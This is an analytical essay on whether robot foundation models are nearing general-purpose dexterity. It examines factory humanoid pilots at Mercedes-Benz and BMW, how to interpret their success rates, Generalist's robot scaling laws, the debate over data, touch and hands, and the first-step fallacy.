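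Some failures come from things that no developer thought to vary. *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test* (2026) chose eight tasks, including stacking blocks and folding clothes, that robot policies generally did well. Without a mirror, at least three of the five policies succeeded 60% of the time or more on seven of the eight tasks. Adding an ordinary mirror, which many bedrooms and bathrooms have, made the policies fail.

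## What robots do reliably in factories and homes

A factory robot's task hardly changes, unlike those in RoboColosseum's open trials, but the robot has to repeat it thousands of times, through long shifts and while its parts wear out. Deployment therefore tests reliability, which short trials cannot measure well. π0.5 succeeded in 75 household trials in a row, but its true success rate could still have been about 95%. By the same calculation, a robot would need more than 3,800 trials without a failure to show that it succeeds at least 99.9% of the time, which would take about a week in a factory.

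Deployment is much weaker evidence of how a robot would handle new tasks, because engineers usually prepare it for one or two jobs. Factories have also had very reliable robots for decades, and nobody considers them general-purpose agents. At the Mercedes-Benz plant in Sindelfingen, Germany, they weld, paint and glue from fixed positions behind safety fences, according to the investor article *Mercedes-Benz Aktie*.

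### Sorting brackets at Mercedes-Benz

On 10 November 2026, Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5. Its predecessor could unscrew a light bulb far more reliably than it could screw one in. The company had tested the new model on Apptronik's humanoid robot, Apollo 2, on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Sindelfingen, Germany, and Kecskemét, Hungary. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) describes the task, known as kitting, in which the robot took metal brackets from bins of loose parts and placed them in trays in the order each vehicle needed. A reasoning model kept track of the workflow, while the VLA controlled the arms and hands. Google DeepMind reported a 96% success rate and called the test a pilot.

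Kitting is a sensible task for a humanoid because the workstation is built for a person. The brackets also lie jumbled in the bin and each vehicle needs a different set, so a machine that repeats a fixed movement cannot do the job.

*Mercedes-Benz Aktie* reports that the robot did the task correctly in 96% of cases, but later treats the figure as four failed hand movements in every hundred. This makes the figure hard to interpret because it is unclear what counted as one attempt. If each tray held ten brackets and errors were independent, a robot that placed 96% of brackets correctly would fill only about 66% of trays without an error. To fill 96% of trays correctly, it would have to place about 99.6% of brackets correctly.

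The precision of a success rate also depends on the number of attempts. A result of 24 successes in 25 attempts would fit a true rate anywhere from 80% to 99%, whereas 960 in 1,000 would narrow the range to about 95% to 97%. Infobae, *Mercedes-Benz Aktie* and the Hungarian business newspaper Világgazdaság's *Már a kecskeméti Mercedes-gyárban is munkába álltak az ember alakú robotok* (2026) all give the percentage but not the number of attempts, the length of the pilot or how often people intervened. *Mercedes-Benz Aktie* adds that the announcement gave no quantities, costs or timetable for regular use.

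Jeff Cardenas, Apptronik's chief executive, said the models improved greatly during a few weeks of further training and lost very little performance when they moved to the factory. The test was therefore not zero-shot. The robot also benefited from a large data-collection effort. Abdullahi (2026), in *Apptronik Debuts New Apollo 2 Humanoid, Launches 90,000-Square-Foot ‘Robot Park’*, reports that Apptronik opened Robot Park in Austin to gather real-world training data with Google DeepMind. Gemini 4 Argon, Google's general AI model, also generated thousands of simulated trials from recorded scenes.

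If Cardenas is right that the loss was small, the policy transferred well from the training site to two working factories. This would be useful evidence about how the policy handles new rooms, the third step on the ladder of transfer, but not about how it handles new tasks. The evidence also comes from the company that sells the robot.

The 96% success rate was for kitting, while the 200 new tasks were a separate evaluation, mostly of laboratory work such as tying a bow on a gift box and moving liquid with a pipette. Another Infobae article combines the two in its opening claim that robots can learn more than 200 new tasks in weeks and perform them in real factories with 96% success, though it later attributes the 96% to kitting. On the 200 tasks, Google DeepMind reported success rates 30% to 100% higher than the previous version's. These are relative improvements, so a 40% success rate would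 rise to between 52% and 80%.

### The last four per cent

Kanishka Rao of Google DeepMind said it would be difficult to close the remaining 4% gap to nearly error-free repetitive work, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots*, which summarizes an Ars Technica report. Carolina Parada, the company's head of robotics, stressed that developers have to choose between the highest accuracy in particular scenarios and being able to do many kinds of tasks.

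RoboColosseum's results fit Parada's remark, since π0.5 did far better after fine-tuning for particular jobs than in the open trials. Google DeepMind claims that Gemini Robotics 2.5 can control "any type of robot" and complete unexpected tasks. Even if the claim is true, Parada's remark suggests that the model is unlikely to reach 96% on those tasks without similar preparation.

A 4% error rate matters most in long jobs. If a job has twenty steps, each step has an independent 96% chance of success, and any failure ends the job, the robot has only about a 44% chance (0.96²⁰) of finishing.

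Recovery changes this considerably. If the robot notices a share r of its failures in time to repair them, and each of these gets one more try with the same chance of success, then

success per step = p + (1 − p) × r × p

The table shows the chance of finishing all twenty steps.

| Success on the first try at each step | No recovery | Half of failures get a second try | All failures get a second try |
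|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 44% | 66% | 97% |
| 99% | 82% | 90% | 99.8% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

A robot that succeeds 96% of the time and gets a second try after every failure would finish more often than one that succeeds 99% of the time and cannot recover. Teaching robots to notice and correct their mistakes may therefore help more than making each movement slightly more accurate.

The last column is optimistic, however, because some errors are irreversible, such as breaking a glass, and others recur because their cause is still there. A gripper that slips off an oily bracket will probably slip again. For jobs without recovery, the share finished without an error would be higher than 44% if failures had a common cause. If they all occurred on a few badly lit days, for example, most jobs on other days would finish without an error.

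The table also cannot show how much recovery would raise the Mercedes-Benz success rate, because the 96% may already include recoveries. Világgazdaság reports that the robots could correct their movements when something went wrong. If these corrections counted toward the success rate, the remaining 4% are failures that the robots did not notice or could not fix, so a second try would help less.

Errors also disrupt kitting less than a twenty-step chain, because a robot that misplaces one bracket can still place the next. But they affect people further along the line. *Mercedes-Benz Aktie* argues that four failures in a hundred are too many for series production, because a worker has to correct them or the line stalls.

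### Ten-hour shifts at BMW

Assembly Magazine (2025) reports that two Figure 02 humanoids, made by the US start-up Figure AI, completed an 11-month pilot at the BMW plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. They took sheet metal parts from racks or bins and placed them on a fixture, where a conventional robot arm welded them. The humanoids worked ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday, for a total of 1,250 hours, and loaded more than 90,000 parts for over 30,000 cars. BMW Group gives the length of the pilot as ten months and concludes that such robots can add measurable value in real production.

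These totals come to about 72 parts an hour, or one every 50 seconds. The pilot involved far more repetitive work than any laboratory trial described so far. But 1,250 hours is only 125 ten-hour shifts, and eleven months contain nearly 240 weekdays, so either the robots did not work full shifts throughout the pilot or the total leaves out time when they were switched on but idle.

A success rate that seems nearly perfect in a laboratory can still mean regular interruptions in a factory. A robot handling 72 parts an hour would handle 720 in a ten-hour shift. If it placed 96% of them correctly, someone would have to deal with about 29 failures per shift. At 99% there would be about seven, and even at 99.9%, slightly more than half of all shifts would include at least one failure.

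The total of 90,000 parts isn't enough to tell which of these rates is closest to the truth, because it leaves out failed placements and how often people helped. Assembly Magazine lists three more informative goals for the robots: cycle time (how long each round of work takes), placement accuracy and the number of interventions. These need to be read together, because a robot can improve its accuracy by working slowly or keep up its speed by relying on human help.

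BMW also plans to use a humanoid robot in Germany to assemble high-voltage batteries and make components. The most useful figure for judging generality would be how much preparation the new jobs take compared with the old one. Another large total of parts handled would mainly add to the evidence of reliability.

### Where people still do part of the work

A person can control a robot remotely to record training demonstrations, to perform the task, or to help the robot when it gets stuck. If an operator does some of the work during a trial, the success rate partly measures the operator's skill. Recording demonstrations before the trial does not cause this problem.

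In 2025, Automotive Manufacturing Solutions reported that Mercedes-Benz workers were using remote control and augmented reality to pass on their expertise to the Apollo robot in real production settings. In the next phase, at the company's Berlin-Marienfelde site, Apollo was to perform key tasks autonomously. Jörg Burzer, a Mercedes-Benz board member, described the collaboration to the publication as "tele-operation on the one hand; AI on the other". Early footage of Apollo in a factory is therefore poor evidence of what a policy could do, unless it is clear that no person was controlling the robot.

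Infobae describes the kitting in the 2026 pilot as autonomous, which suggests a real change since Burzer's remark. People may still have stepped in when the robot could not correct itself, and a count of those interventions would be at least as useful as the success rate.

The number of interventions largely determines how much labour a robot saves. A robot that handles 72 parts an hour and needs help with 4% of them will need about three interventions an hour. If each takes two minutes, one person could look after at most ten such robots, and fewer in practice because some would need help at the same time. If the robots handled 99.9% of parts without help, each would need an intervention about once in 14 hours, and the same person could supervise a large fleet. Improving from 96% to 99.9% could therefore matter more to a factory than improving from 50%, where the robot would hardly be worth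 installing, to 96%.

Robots also need people to set them up. Márta Enyedi, who heads Hungarian sales for Teradyne Robotics, told Világgazdaság that AI could automate jobs that used to be too complex, including assembly, picking loose parts and inspecting products with cameras. But a shortage of skilled staff could slow adoption, particularly in small and medium-sized firms, which often have no engineers to plan and introduce such systems. A robot that could learn an unfamiliar job from a spoken explanation would make this shortage much less of an obstacle. The few weeks of training before the Mercedes-Benz pilot suggest that the obstacle is shrinking, at least for companies that can work directly with Google DeepMind.

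### From the factory to the living room

Evidence from homes still comes mostly from demonstrations rather than deployments. Boston Dynamics' *Tools for Your To Do List with Spot and Gemini Robotics* describes a video in which Spot, a four-legged robot designed for factories and power plants, picks up shoes and soda cans in a house. The project grew out of a 2025 hackathon. The developers did not have to program every step because a general model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, interpreted the scene. That model is an earlier version of Google's reasoning model for robots. The video is not evidence that Spot could tidy a room every evening for a year.

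Reliability is also harder to achieve and measure in a home. In a factory, engineers can keep the bins, parts and lighting much the same, and a fault that affects one part in a hundred appears several times a shift. A household robot might do a twenty-step chore once a day, in a room where people keep moving things. If each step succeeded 99% of the time and the robot couldn't recover from errors, it would fail about once every five or six days. At 99.9% per step, it would fail about once every seven weeks. Many owners might accept that rate for laundry, but not for anything involving a hot stove.

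Homes usually have no technician to deal with these failures, so the owner has to do it or the company has to help remotely. A remote operator would need to see through the robot's cameras, which raises a privacy problem that hardly exists at a workstation for sorting brackets. Gemini Robotics 2.5 already runs on cloud servers, and UA.News notes that this delays command processing.

People and pets may also be close to the robot at any time. Google DeepMind reports that safe completion of tasks near people improved by 43% with the new model in the laboratory, but press accounts give only this relative gain, so it is unclear how often the robot still did something unsafe or failed to finish. In RoboColosseum's trials in real homes, a different humanoid running older models completed no chores. This suggests that 96% at one factory workstation is a poor guide to how a robot would do in a house.

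## Whether more robot data will produce general dexterity

Robots can now do one job well after careful preparation, but they still perform badly when given many jobs without it. Some researchers expect more data and larger models to fix this, as they did for language models. Others argue that the data lacks something dexterity requires, or that nobody can collect enough of it soon. The largest robotics conference ended in 2025 with a debate about whether data would "solve" the field, according to *Maybe Data Really is All You Need*.

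In 2021 Wojciech Zaremba revealed on a podcast that OpenAI had disbanded its robotics team. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI disbands its robotics research team*, he said the company made "gigantic progress" wherever it had access to data, and that a lack of data was holding robotics back. A spokesperson said the company had made the decision in October 2020, and that other work, such as learning from human feedback, was progressing faster.

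The Rubik's cube policy had plenty of training data, about 13,000 years of simulated experience, but all of it involved one hand and one cube, whereas language models were learning from text about almost everything. Zaremba said the team had once expected to go very far with self-generated data and reinforcement learning, but he now thought pretraining supplied "IQ points" 100 times more efficiently. He still believed in the team's approach and thought a robotics company would have continued with it. OpenAI's closure of the team therefore shows which route to general AI it thought was quickest in 2020. The closure is weak evidence that robots cannot learn this way, since nobody had yet tried the approach with large amounts of varied physical data.

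### A scaling law for movement

A scaling law is a formula that predicts how a model's error falls as its developers add data, computing power or parameters. Developers of language models use such laws to estimate how much better a larger model would perform before they pay to train it. In November 2025, the start-up Generalist AI announced that it had found a scaling law for robots.

Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* describes a model trained on 270,000 hours of recordings of people handling objects in homes, warehouses and workplaces. To measure the effect of data, the company pretrained copies on different amounts of it and fine-tuned each copy on the same 16 sets of tasks. It then measured how well each copy predicted the next movement in recordings held back from training. The results fitted

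L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

where L is the prediction error, D is the number of recorded movement sequences in pretraining, and D_c and α are constants fitted to the measurements. Each doubling of the data multiplies the error by 2^(−α). For a set of tasks that involves sorting, buttoning and hanging clothes, Generalist used the formula to forecast the error with a billion sequences.

How much additional data reduces the error depends on α. If α is 0.5, doubling the data cuts the error by 29%, and halving the error takes four times the data. If α is 0.1, doubling the data cuts the error by only 7%, and halving the error takes 1,024 times the data. Generalist's text gives the formula without a value for α, so it supports the claim that more data helps but not any estimate of how much data would be enough.

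A model with 1 billion parameters soon stopped benefiting from more data, while models with 6 and 7 billion continued to improve. Generalist suggests earlier researchers had not seen this because their datasets were too small to saturate a model.

Prediction error is an imperfect measure of success. A robot spends much of a typical task moving through empty space, where its next movement is easy to predict, but a small mistake at the moment of contact can still make it drop the object. Generalist therefore also ran trials on real robots, hiding which model was in control. With 5.6 hours of fine-tuning data, more pretraining led to a higher success rate. The highest rates, up to 99%, required more than 550 hours of fine-tuning data.

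These trials show that pretraining helps a robot learn a task that people then teach it. For a task with no fine-tuning, the company reported that prediction error fell but gave no success rate. Generalist also found that the quality and variety of recordings mattered more than their volume. In one comparison, a model pretrained on two kinds of recordings from the same supplier had about 3% higher prediction error on dexterous tasks than a model pretrained on either kind alone, although it did better on another measure of fit. An hour of some data is therefore more useful than an hour of other data, which makes any scaling law stated in hours or sequences less dependable.

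### The tasks behind the 99%

Generalist's *GEN-1*, published in April 2026, reports an average success rate of 99% with about one hour of robot data per task. The pretraining data included no robot data. By that April, the company had more than half a million hours of recordings, made by people wearing pincers that record small movements and images during manual work. *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* calls these pincers "data hands".

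Generalist showed six tasks and gave comparative success rates for three of them:

| Task | Run without intervention | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | Over 200 times | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | Over 200 times | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | Over 100 times | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Packing blocks | Over 1,800 times | – | – | – |
| Folding T-shirts | 86 times | – | – | – |
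| Kitting car parts | Over an hour | – | – | – |

The company's overall averages for the older models, 19% without pretraining and 64% for GEN-0, equal the averages of the three tasks with figures, so the 99% headline figure seems to cover three tasks rather than six.

The long runs are impressive, but the block-packing run is stronger evidence of reliability than the shirt-folding run. A robot with a true success rate of 99% would have about one chance in 72 million of packing 1,800 blocks in a row, so the true rate on that task must be higher. Folding 86 shirts in a row is compatible with a true rate of about 96%, and the rate could be lower still if the company chose its best run.

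The rise from 19% to 64% is clearer evidence for pretraining than the further rise to 99%, because Generalist compared GEN-0 with a version of the same model trained from scratch. The further rise, with GEN-1, has several possible causes. Generalist used more data and computing power, but it also changed the pretraining method, added reinforcement learning and human guidance, and altered how the model runs on the robot. The company says "system" describes GEN-1 more accurately than "model".

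One hour of robot data is very little for learning both a new task and a new body, so GEN-1 probably transferred something substantial from the recordings of people. But it was still prepared separately for each job, which it then repeated under similar conditions, as in a factory. Generalist acknowledges that some tasks it tried did not reach 99% reliability, and that others would need even higher reliability to be useful.

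### New tasks from a few seconds of demonstration

The evaluation of the company's next model comes closer to testing unfamiliar tasks. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* (August 2026) describes a model with a 30-second memory. An operator inserts one 3-to-12-second recording of a task into this memory, and the robot attempts the task immediately, with no change to the model's weights. It succeeded 59% of the time across ten short tasks, including opening jars, handling zippers and taking money out of a wallet. After ten small updates to the weights, using five minutes of recordings per task, the success rate rose to 83%.

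Generalist had not trained the model to learn from examples in this way. In one trial, the model had seen five minutes of people sweeping a block into a bowl with a brush. When given a dustpan instead, it lifted the block and tipped it into the bowl. The company searched descriptions of about 1.9 million scenes in the pretraining data and found nothing similar. Such a search can miss a relevant recording that was described differently, which also made π0.7's air fryer result hard to judge. But missed recordings are less likely to explain results on ten varied tasks than on one.

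By Chollet's definition, this is closer to intelligence than a 99% success rate on boxes, because the model learned each skill from so little experience. It is weaker evidence for scaling. The model's prediction error fell throughout more than eight months of pretraining, but Generalist also changed the model's design during that time. The company says it cannot yet see where the improvement will level off. It has not published data showing how success on new tasks changes with the amount of pretraining data, and outsiders have not confirmed the figures.

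### Robots that learn on the job

Generalist's data come from people. Sergey Levine, a UC Berkeley professor and co-founder of Physical Intelligence, puts more weight on robots' own experience. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think* (2025), he said the company wants models that could in principle control any robot to perform any task. He hopes for a "self-improvement flywheel", in which robots improve from the experience they collect while working, so people give them more work.

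Most robot models still learn mainly from demonstrations, as Levine noted in *Robotic Learning with Autonomous Data*, a 2026 talk in which he discussed methods that would let them improve through their own attempts. Physical Intelligence's reinforcement learning on espresso, boxes and laundry is early evidence that this works for known jobs. In Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task*, his colleagues Karol Hausman and Tobi Springenberg say that robots have had adequate hardware but lacked intelligence.

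The cycle in which deployed robots collect data that improves them is hard to start. Customers will not deploy a robot that fails at most household jobs, and a robot that works only at one factory station collects the same experience over and over. Levine seems aware of this. On the podcast Automated, he discussed which experiences are useful to a robot, using the child psychology term "zone of proximal development" for the range of tasks a learner can almost do. XLand's task filter applied much the same principle in simulation, but a company cannot create suitable real kitchens on demand.

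### Goldberg's 100,000 years

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at UC Berkeley and co-founder of the parcel-sorting company Ambi Robotics, accepts that learning from data will eventually produce general-purpose robots. He disputes how soon. Goldberg (2025), in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the training data of a large vision-language model. He credits the conversion to Kevin Black of Physical Intelligence. The largest robot dataset he knew of held about one year of experience, which many people and robots working in parallel had collected in under a year. At that rate,

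time needed = 100,000 years of data / 1 year of data per year = 100,000 years

Goldberg is comparing amounts of data, not making a forecast, and the comparison depends on some large assumptions: that robots need as many hours of data as language models, that the rate of collection stays constant, and that only recordings with robot movements count.

Later figures change the result considerably. Generalist's half a million hours equal about 57 years of continuous recording, and at its stated rate of 10,000 new hours a week, the company adds about 59 years of data per year. Reaching 100,000 years would then take roughly 1,700 years, or just under eleven if the rate doubled annually. Generalist said in November 2025 that collection was accelerating, but an increase from 270,000 to half a million hours in five months is about 10,500 hours a week, hardly faster than before. The actual increase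 could be somewhat larger, because Generalist gives the total only as "over half a million" hours.

Nobody knows whether robots need 100,000 years of data, as Goldberg estimates. The answer depends partly on the scaling law's exponent, α, which determines how quickly prediction error falls as data increases. If α were 0.5, halving the error reached with half a million hours of data would take 2 million hours in total, and Generalist could collect the remaining 1.5 million in about three years at its present rate. If α were 0.1, it would take 512 million hours, or about 58,000 years of recordings, and Goldberg's estimate would look reasonable, although it isn't based on scaling laws.

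Better training methods can also reduce the amount of robot data needed, though they have not yet removed the need for more. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) argues that even very large robot datasets cover the physical world sparsely, so what a model learns from each recording matters as much as the number of recordings. Its model, VLAct, kept part of a pretrained vision-language model frozen and learned movements in several formats at once. On a simulated humanoid absent from its pretraining, VLAct reached 49.5% success with a fifth of the available task data, while Nvidia's GR00T N1.6 reached 47.6% with all of it. On RoboDojo, a harder simulated test, VLAct succeeded only 7.6% of the time, though this still ranked sixth of 35 policies.

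Goldberg proposes putting useful robots to work now by combining learning with what he calls "good old-fashioned engineering". Engineers divide a job into modules, such as locating an object and planning a path, and use methods based on geometry and physics wherever these are reliable. They can test and replace each module separately. Ambi's machines sort parcels this way, and people help a few times an hour when a machine drops a package. Over four years, the machines together collected 22 years of data from more than 100 million parcels. The company used this data to improve the machines and to develop one that stacks packages.

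Goldberg and Levine therefore both want a flywheel, but Goldberg would start it with engineered robots in narrow jobs. Ambi's experience shows that this approach can produce a lot of data. It also shows the approach's limits, since going from sorting parcels to stacking them is a much smaller step than going from handling parcels to handling laundry.

### Human video, simulation and other substitutes

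The easiest way around the data gap would be to learn from something other than robots. Joel Jang, a researcher at Nvidia writing in a personal capacity, argues for recordings of people in *World Models and the Data Problem in Robotics* (2026), calling human experience the only scalable path. Recording people is also faster. *Retrieve, Don't Retrain* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that a task takes roughly 18 times as long to record by steering a robot as with a human hand.

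Goldberg doubts that online video will be enough. He estimates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of it, so all of it would fill only a third of the data gap he describes. Ordinary video also records a scene in only two dimensions, and software cannot yet recover finger movements from it precisely enough. The data hands, which Goldberg's essay did not consider, partly avoid this problem by recording the movements directly.

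He is equally sceptical of simulation for handling objects. A simulator can teach a robot to walk or do a backflip, but an error of less than a millimetre in simulating contact can determine whether a gripper holds a glass or drops it. OpenAI overcame such errors for one object by randomizing the simulations in which it trained robot hands, but this took a great deal of adjustment. Neither side has shown that this approach would work for thousands of different objects at reasonable cost.

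Levine is confident in scaling, but he too has doubts about substitutes for robot data. According to readers' comments on his essay *Sporks of AGI*, he argues that simulations, human videos and hand-held grippers each differ from a real robot, and that a more capable model is better at detecting the difference. It may therefore learn to treat the substitute as a separate world and transfer less from it to the real robot. Preventing the model from detecting the difference would make it less capable. On this view, substitute data can supplement robot data but not replace them.

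One reader objected that a tennis player acquires most skills in drills before facing strong opponents, so the useful question is how much real experience a robot needs. For a few tasks, GEN-1 needed about one hour, after training on half a million hours of substitute data. That result is hard to reconcile with a strong version of Levine's argument, but it fits a weaker version, since the model still needed the hour and pincers are an unusually close substitute for a robot's gripper. Another reader pointed out that recordings made with grippers may be a poor substitute for data from robots with five-fingered hands.

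### Touch and force

Rodney Brooks, a former MIT professor who has built robots for decades, argues that most of these recordings are the wrong kind of data, however many there are. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he criticizes humanoid companies such as Figure and Tesla, which said in 2025 that they would train robots on video of people at work. His own company makes wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid makers for investors.

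He starts with earlier successes in learning from data. Speech recognition worked after engineers had divided sound into short frames and frequency bands, using techniques developed for telephone networks. Image recognition relied on networks whose structure was inspired by the visual system of cats and monkeys. Language models receive text already split into meaningful pieces. In each case, people had long known how to capture the signal, store it and send it to someone else who could understand it, but they have no comparable technology for touch.

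The human hand depends heavily on touch. Brooks cites an estimate of 17,000 receptors in the hairless skin of the hand, about 1,000 of them at each fingertip. Muscles and tendons also sense force. He describes two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, her fingertips are anaesthetized, and she fumbles repeatedly and takes about four times as long.

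The match test shows that touch makes a hand faster and surer, but not that dexterity is impossible without it, since the woman still lit the match with numb fingertips. Unlike a robot trained on video without touch data, though, she could still feel with the rest of her hand and had learned the skill with working fingertips.

Wearable grippers partly make up for the lack of touch data. The wearer can feel an object resist and adjusts the movement, so the recording contains some of the effects of touch even if it contains no forces. Generalist says that people controlling a robot remotely, by contrast, are slow and hesitant because they lack force feedback. But a robot trained on wearable recordings without force data must infer what the wearer felt from other signals. This may be possible when a shirt visibly bunches up, but less so when a screw starts to cross-thread.

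Other researchers are trying to record touch. Brooks describes a device from Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT in which a person's gloved hand moves a robot hand attached alongside it. The robot hand has touch sensors, and the person feels forces at the joints. Brooks calls it a step beyond visual data but far from capturing what people feel. The recent grip-force policies that learned from simulated touch also weaken the claim that no one is addressing the problem.

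Brooks also objects that robots learn a policy that reacts to each observation in turn, whereas people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. Recent robot systems have a separate model that plans steps like "open the drawer", but Brooks is concerned with much finer plans, such as how to roll a match between two fingers.

### Experiments that could settle the dispute

The most useful experiment would measure how success on unseen tasks changes with the amount of pretraining data. A developer would train models of the same design on, say, 5,000, 50,000 and 500,000 hours of data, and outsiders would choose the test tasks. A steady rise in success across unrelated tasks would support Generalist's view. If success rose only on tasks that closely resembled the training data, each new kind of job would need its own recordings, and Goldberg's gap would be much harder to close.

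In a small academic experiment, Park and colleagues trained a policy, then let it look up recordings of a different robot body doing a task. In a simulated game of pushing a T-shaped block to a target angle, success on seven unseen angles rose from 6.0% to 34.9% as the researchers added recordings without retraining the policy. Success at an angle often improved before they added recordings for that angle, so the policy was combining nearby examples. On five unseen two-armed tasks, success was 4.0% without the recordings and 31.5% with them. Replaying the closest recording achieved 26.0%, so most of the gain came from having an example of the task rather than from generalizing beyond the examples.

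Touch calls for a comparison of two such curves, one with touch sensors and one without. If touch only lowers D_c, a model without it can catch up by training on more data. If touch raises α, its advantage grows with every doubling. Brooks's argument suggests a more serious possibility, which Generalist's formula leaves out:

L(D) = E + (D_c / D)^α

Here E is the error that remains however much data the model has, because its inputs lack the necessary information. Over a limited range of data, a curve with a small E can look almost the same as one where E is zero, so a good fit to existing data does not rule out such an error. If E is above zero, adding touch data would reduce it, while adding more video would not.

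Dexterity also depends on the robot's hands. Grippers with two parallel fingers date from the 1960s and are still the most common robot hands. Brooks writes that nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for real industrial use, and The Investor's Podcast's *The Real Robotics Timeline w/ Ken Goldberg* lists among its topics why simpler grippers often outperform human-like hands. Google DeepMind's uneven results with the jointed SharpaWave hand suggest that such hands are becoming more capable but are still unreliable.

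A fair test would give both kinds of hand the same tasks and the same hours of training data. It should also include people wearing pincers, to show what two fingers can do under expert control. Generalist's dataset already covers jobs such as peeling potatoes and threading bolts. If people can do most household work with pincers, Hausman and Springenberg are largely right that intelligence is the bottleneck, and general-purpose robots may not need human-like hands. That result would not answer Brooks's objection, because he is judging humanoids by the claim that they can do any manual job a person can. He mentions a proposed challenge in which a robot must clean peanut butter off its own hand.

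### How the predictions are faring

Brooks reports that investors told him in 2025 that humanoids would take over most human jobs within two years. More than half of that time has passed, and the best-documented humanoids still do one or two tasks in factory pilots, so the prediction will almost certainly turn out to be wrong.

In the same essay, Brooks predicted that the first profitable deployment of humanoids with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away, so not before late 2035. The prediction has held so far. The BMW and Mercedes-Benz pilots are the most serious challenge to it, but neither company has published figures showing that the robots earned more than they cost. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) includes humanoids among the new predictions he will review each January until 2036.

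Generalist predicted in April 2026 that its next generation of models would master more complex tasks and need less data for each. Four months later, GEN-1.5 needed five minutes of recordings instead of an hour, which supports the prediction about data. But its tasks were short and simple, and its success rate was 83% rather than 99%, so the prediction about complex tasks remains unproven.

In September 2025, Levine gave 2030 as his median estimate for robots that run households entirely autonomously. Humanoid robots failed at every chore in RoboColosseum's home trials, which shows how much progress that would require, though the trials did not use the newest models. Levine and Brooks could both be right, because a wheeled robot with two simple grippers might run a household without a humanoid body or a human sense of touch.

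## Whether a successful demonstration is a step toward generality

Levine and Brooks disagree about when robots will be able to do certain jobs. Researchers also disagree about whether a successful demonstration is evidence that general-purpose agents are nearer. Two people can accept every figure in a robotics paper and still reach opposite conclusions on this question.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on new evidence, helps to locate the disagreement:

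new odds = old odds × P(result, if general agents are near) / P(result, if they are far off)

Suppose a laboratory had a 90% chance of teaching a robot hand to turn a Rubik's cube if general agents were near, and a 75% chance if they were far off, because a determined team can engineer a single skill either way. Success would then make the odds that general agents are near only 1.2 times what they were before. For a robot doing a job that a stranger had just thought of, the two chances might be 90% and 10%, and success would raise the odds ninefold. These percentages are invented, but they illustrate how a sceptic can admire the robot hand and barely change their mind about general agents.

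### The first-step fallacy

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an early critic of AI, thought the field had overrated its successes from the start. *A History of First Step Fallacies* (Dreyfus, 2012) describes a belief that AI research is moving along a continuum that ends in true AI, so that any improvement to a program counts as progress. Dreyfus called this the first-step fallacy, a term from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward the moon.

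In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) lists treating a narrow success as a step toward general intelligence as the first of four fallacies that she blames for decades of overconfident forecasts. People hailed the chess computer Deep Blue as the first step of an AI revolution, and IBM called its quiz-playing system Watson a first step into a new era of computing. For Dreyfus, the unexpected obstacle was always common sense, the everyday knowledge that people use without noticing, and a chess program can improve without gaining any of it.

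The monkey analogy depends on how the work grows from one achievement to the next. Suppose the first job takes a team c months and each further, unrelated job takes r times as long as the one before. The total for n jobs is

c × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r), or c × n if r = 1

OpenAI took about 15 months to go from turning a block in a robot hand to solving a Rubik's Cube with one. If each new job took 80% as long as the last, the total would never exceed 75 months, however many jobs the team added. If each took as long as the last, a hundred jobs would take 125 years. Whether a demonstration was a step toward generality therefore depends mostly on the ratio between the time one job takes and the time the next one takes. A single demonstration can be used to estimate how long one job takes, but not that ratio. The ratio can also change, since teams tend to start with the jobs they expect to be easiest.

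The words that researchers choose can make r seem smaller than it is. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticized colleagues who gave parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND". He suggested renaming such a routine "G0034" to see whether anyone would still believe it understood something. Mitchell applies his point to the word "learning", because people can normally use what they have learned elsewhere, while machines often cannot. The terms "hide-and-seek" and "tool use" have a similar effect. Fewer readers would have thought of human evolution if OpenAI had described the same result as one set of discs beginning to push wedges against barriers after 100 million games.

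Pointing out the fallacy shows that an early success may not be a step toward general AI, but it doesn't rule out that it is one. Sceptics have also mistaken temporary obstacles for permanent ones. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, mocked an argument that a computer-controlled arm could not be expected to move fast enough for ping-pong, a game robots can now play.

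Mitchell cites a description of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, as a "step toward general intelligence". That description looks better now than it did in 2021, which makes it an awkward example for her. But developers did more than make GPT-3 bigger to get to today's models. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that language models without an extra reasoning stage still do poorly on a set of simple grid puzzles that Chollet published in 2019. The foundation, which Chollet co-founded, credits the breakthrough to models that work through a problem at length before answering. GPT-3 was apparently a step toward something much more general, but few people at the time could have identified this later change.

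A better reply to the fallacy is that a series of results can provide evidence about r that one result cannot. In a convincing series, a developer would give successive versions of a system the same test, with tasks that outsiders choose. One version might handle new objects, the next new rooms as well, and a later one new tasks, while keeping the earlier abilities. The recordings needed to prepare for each unfamiliar job would fall from perhaps a hundred hours to ten and then to one, while the jobs stayed as long and the success rate as high.

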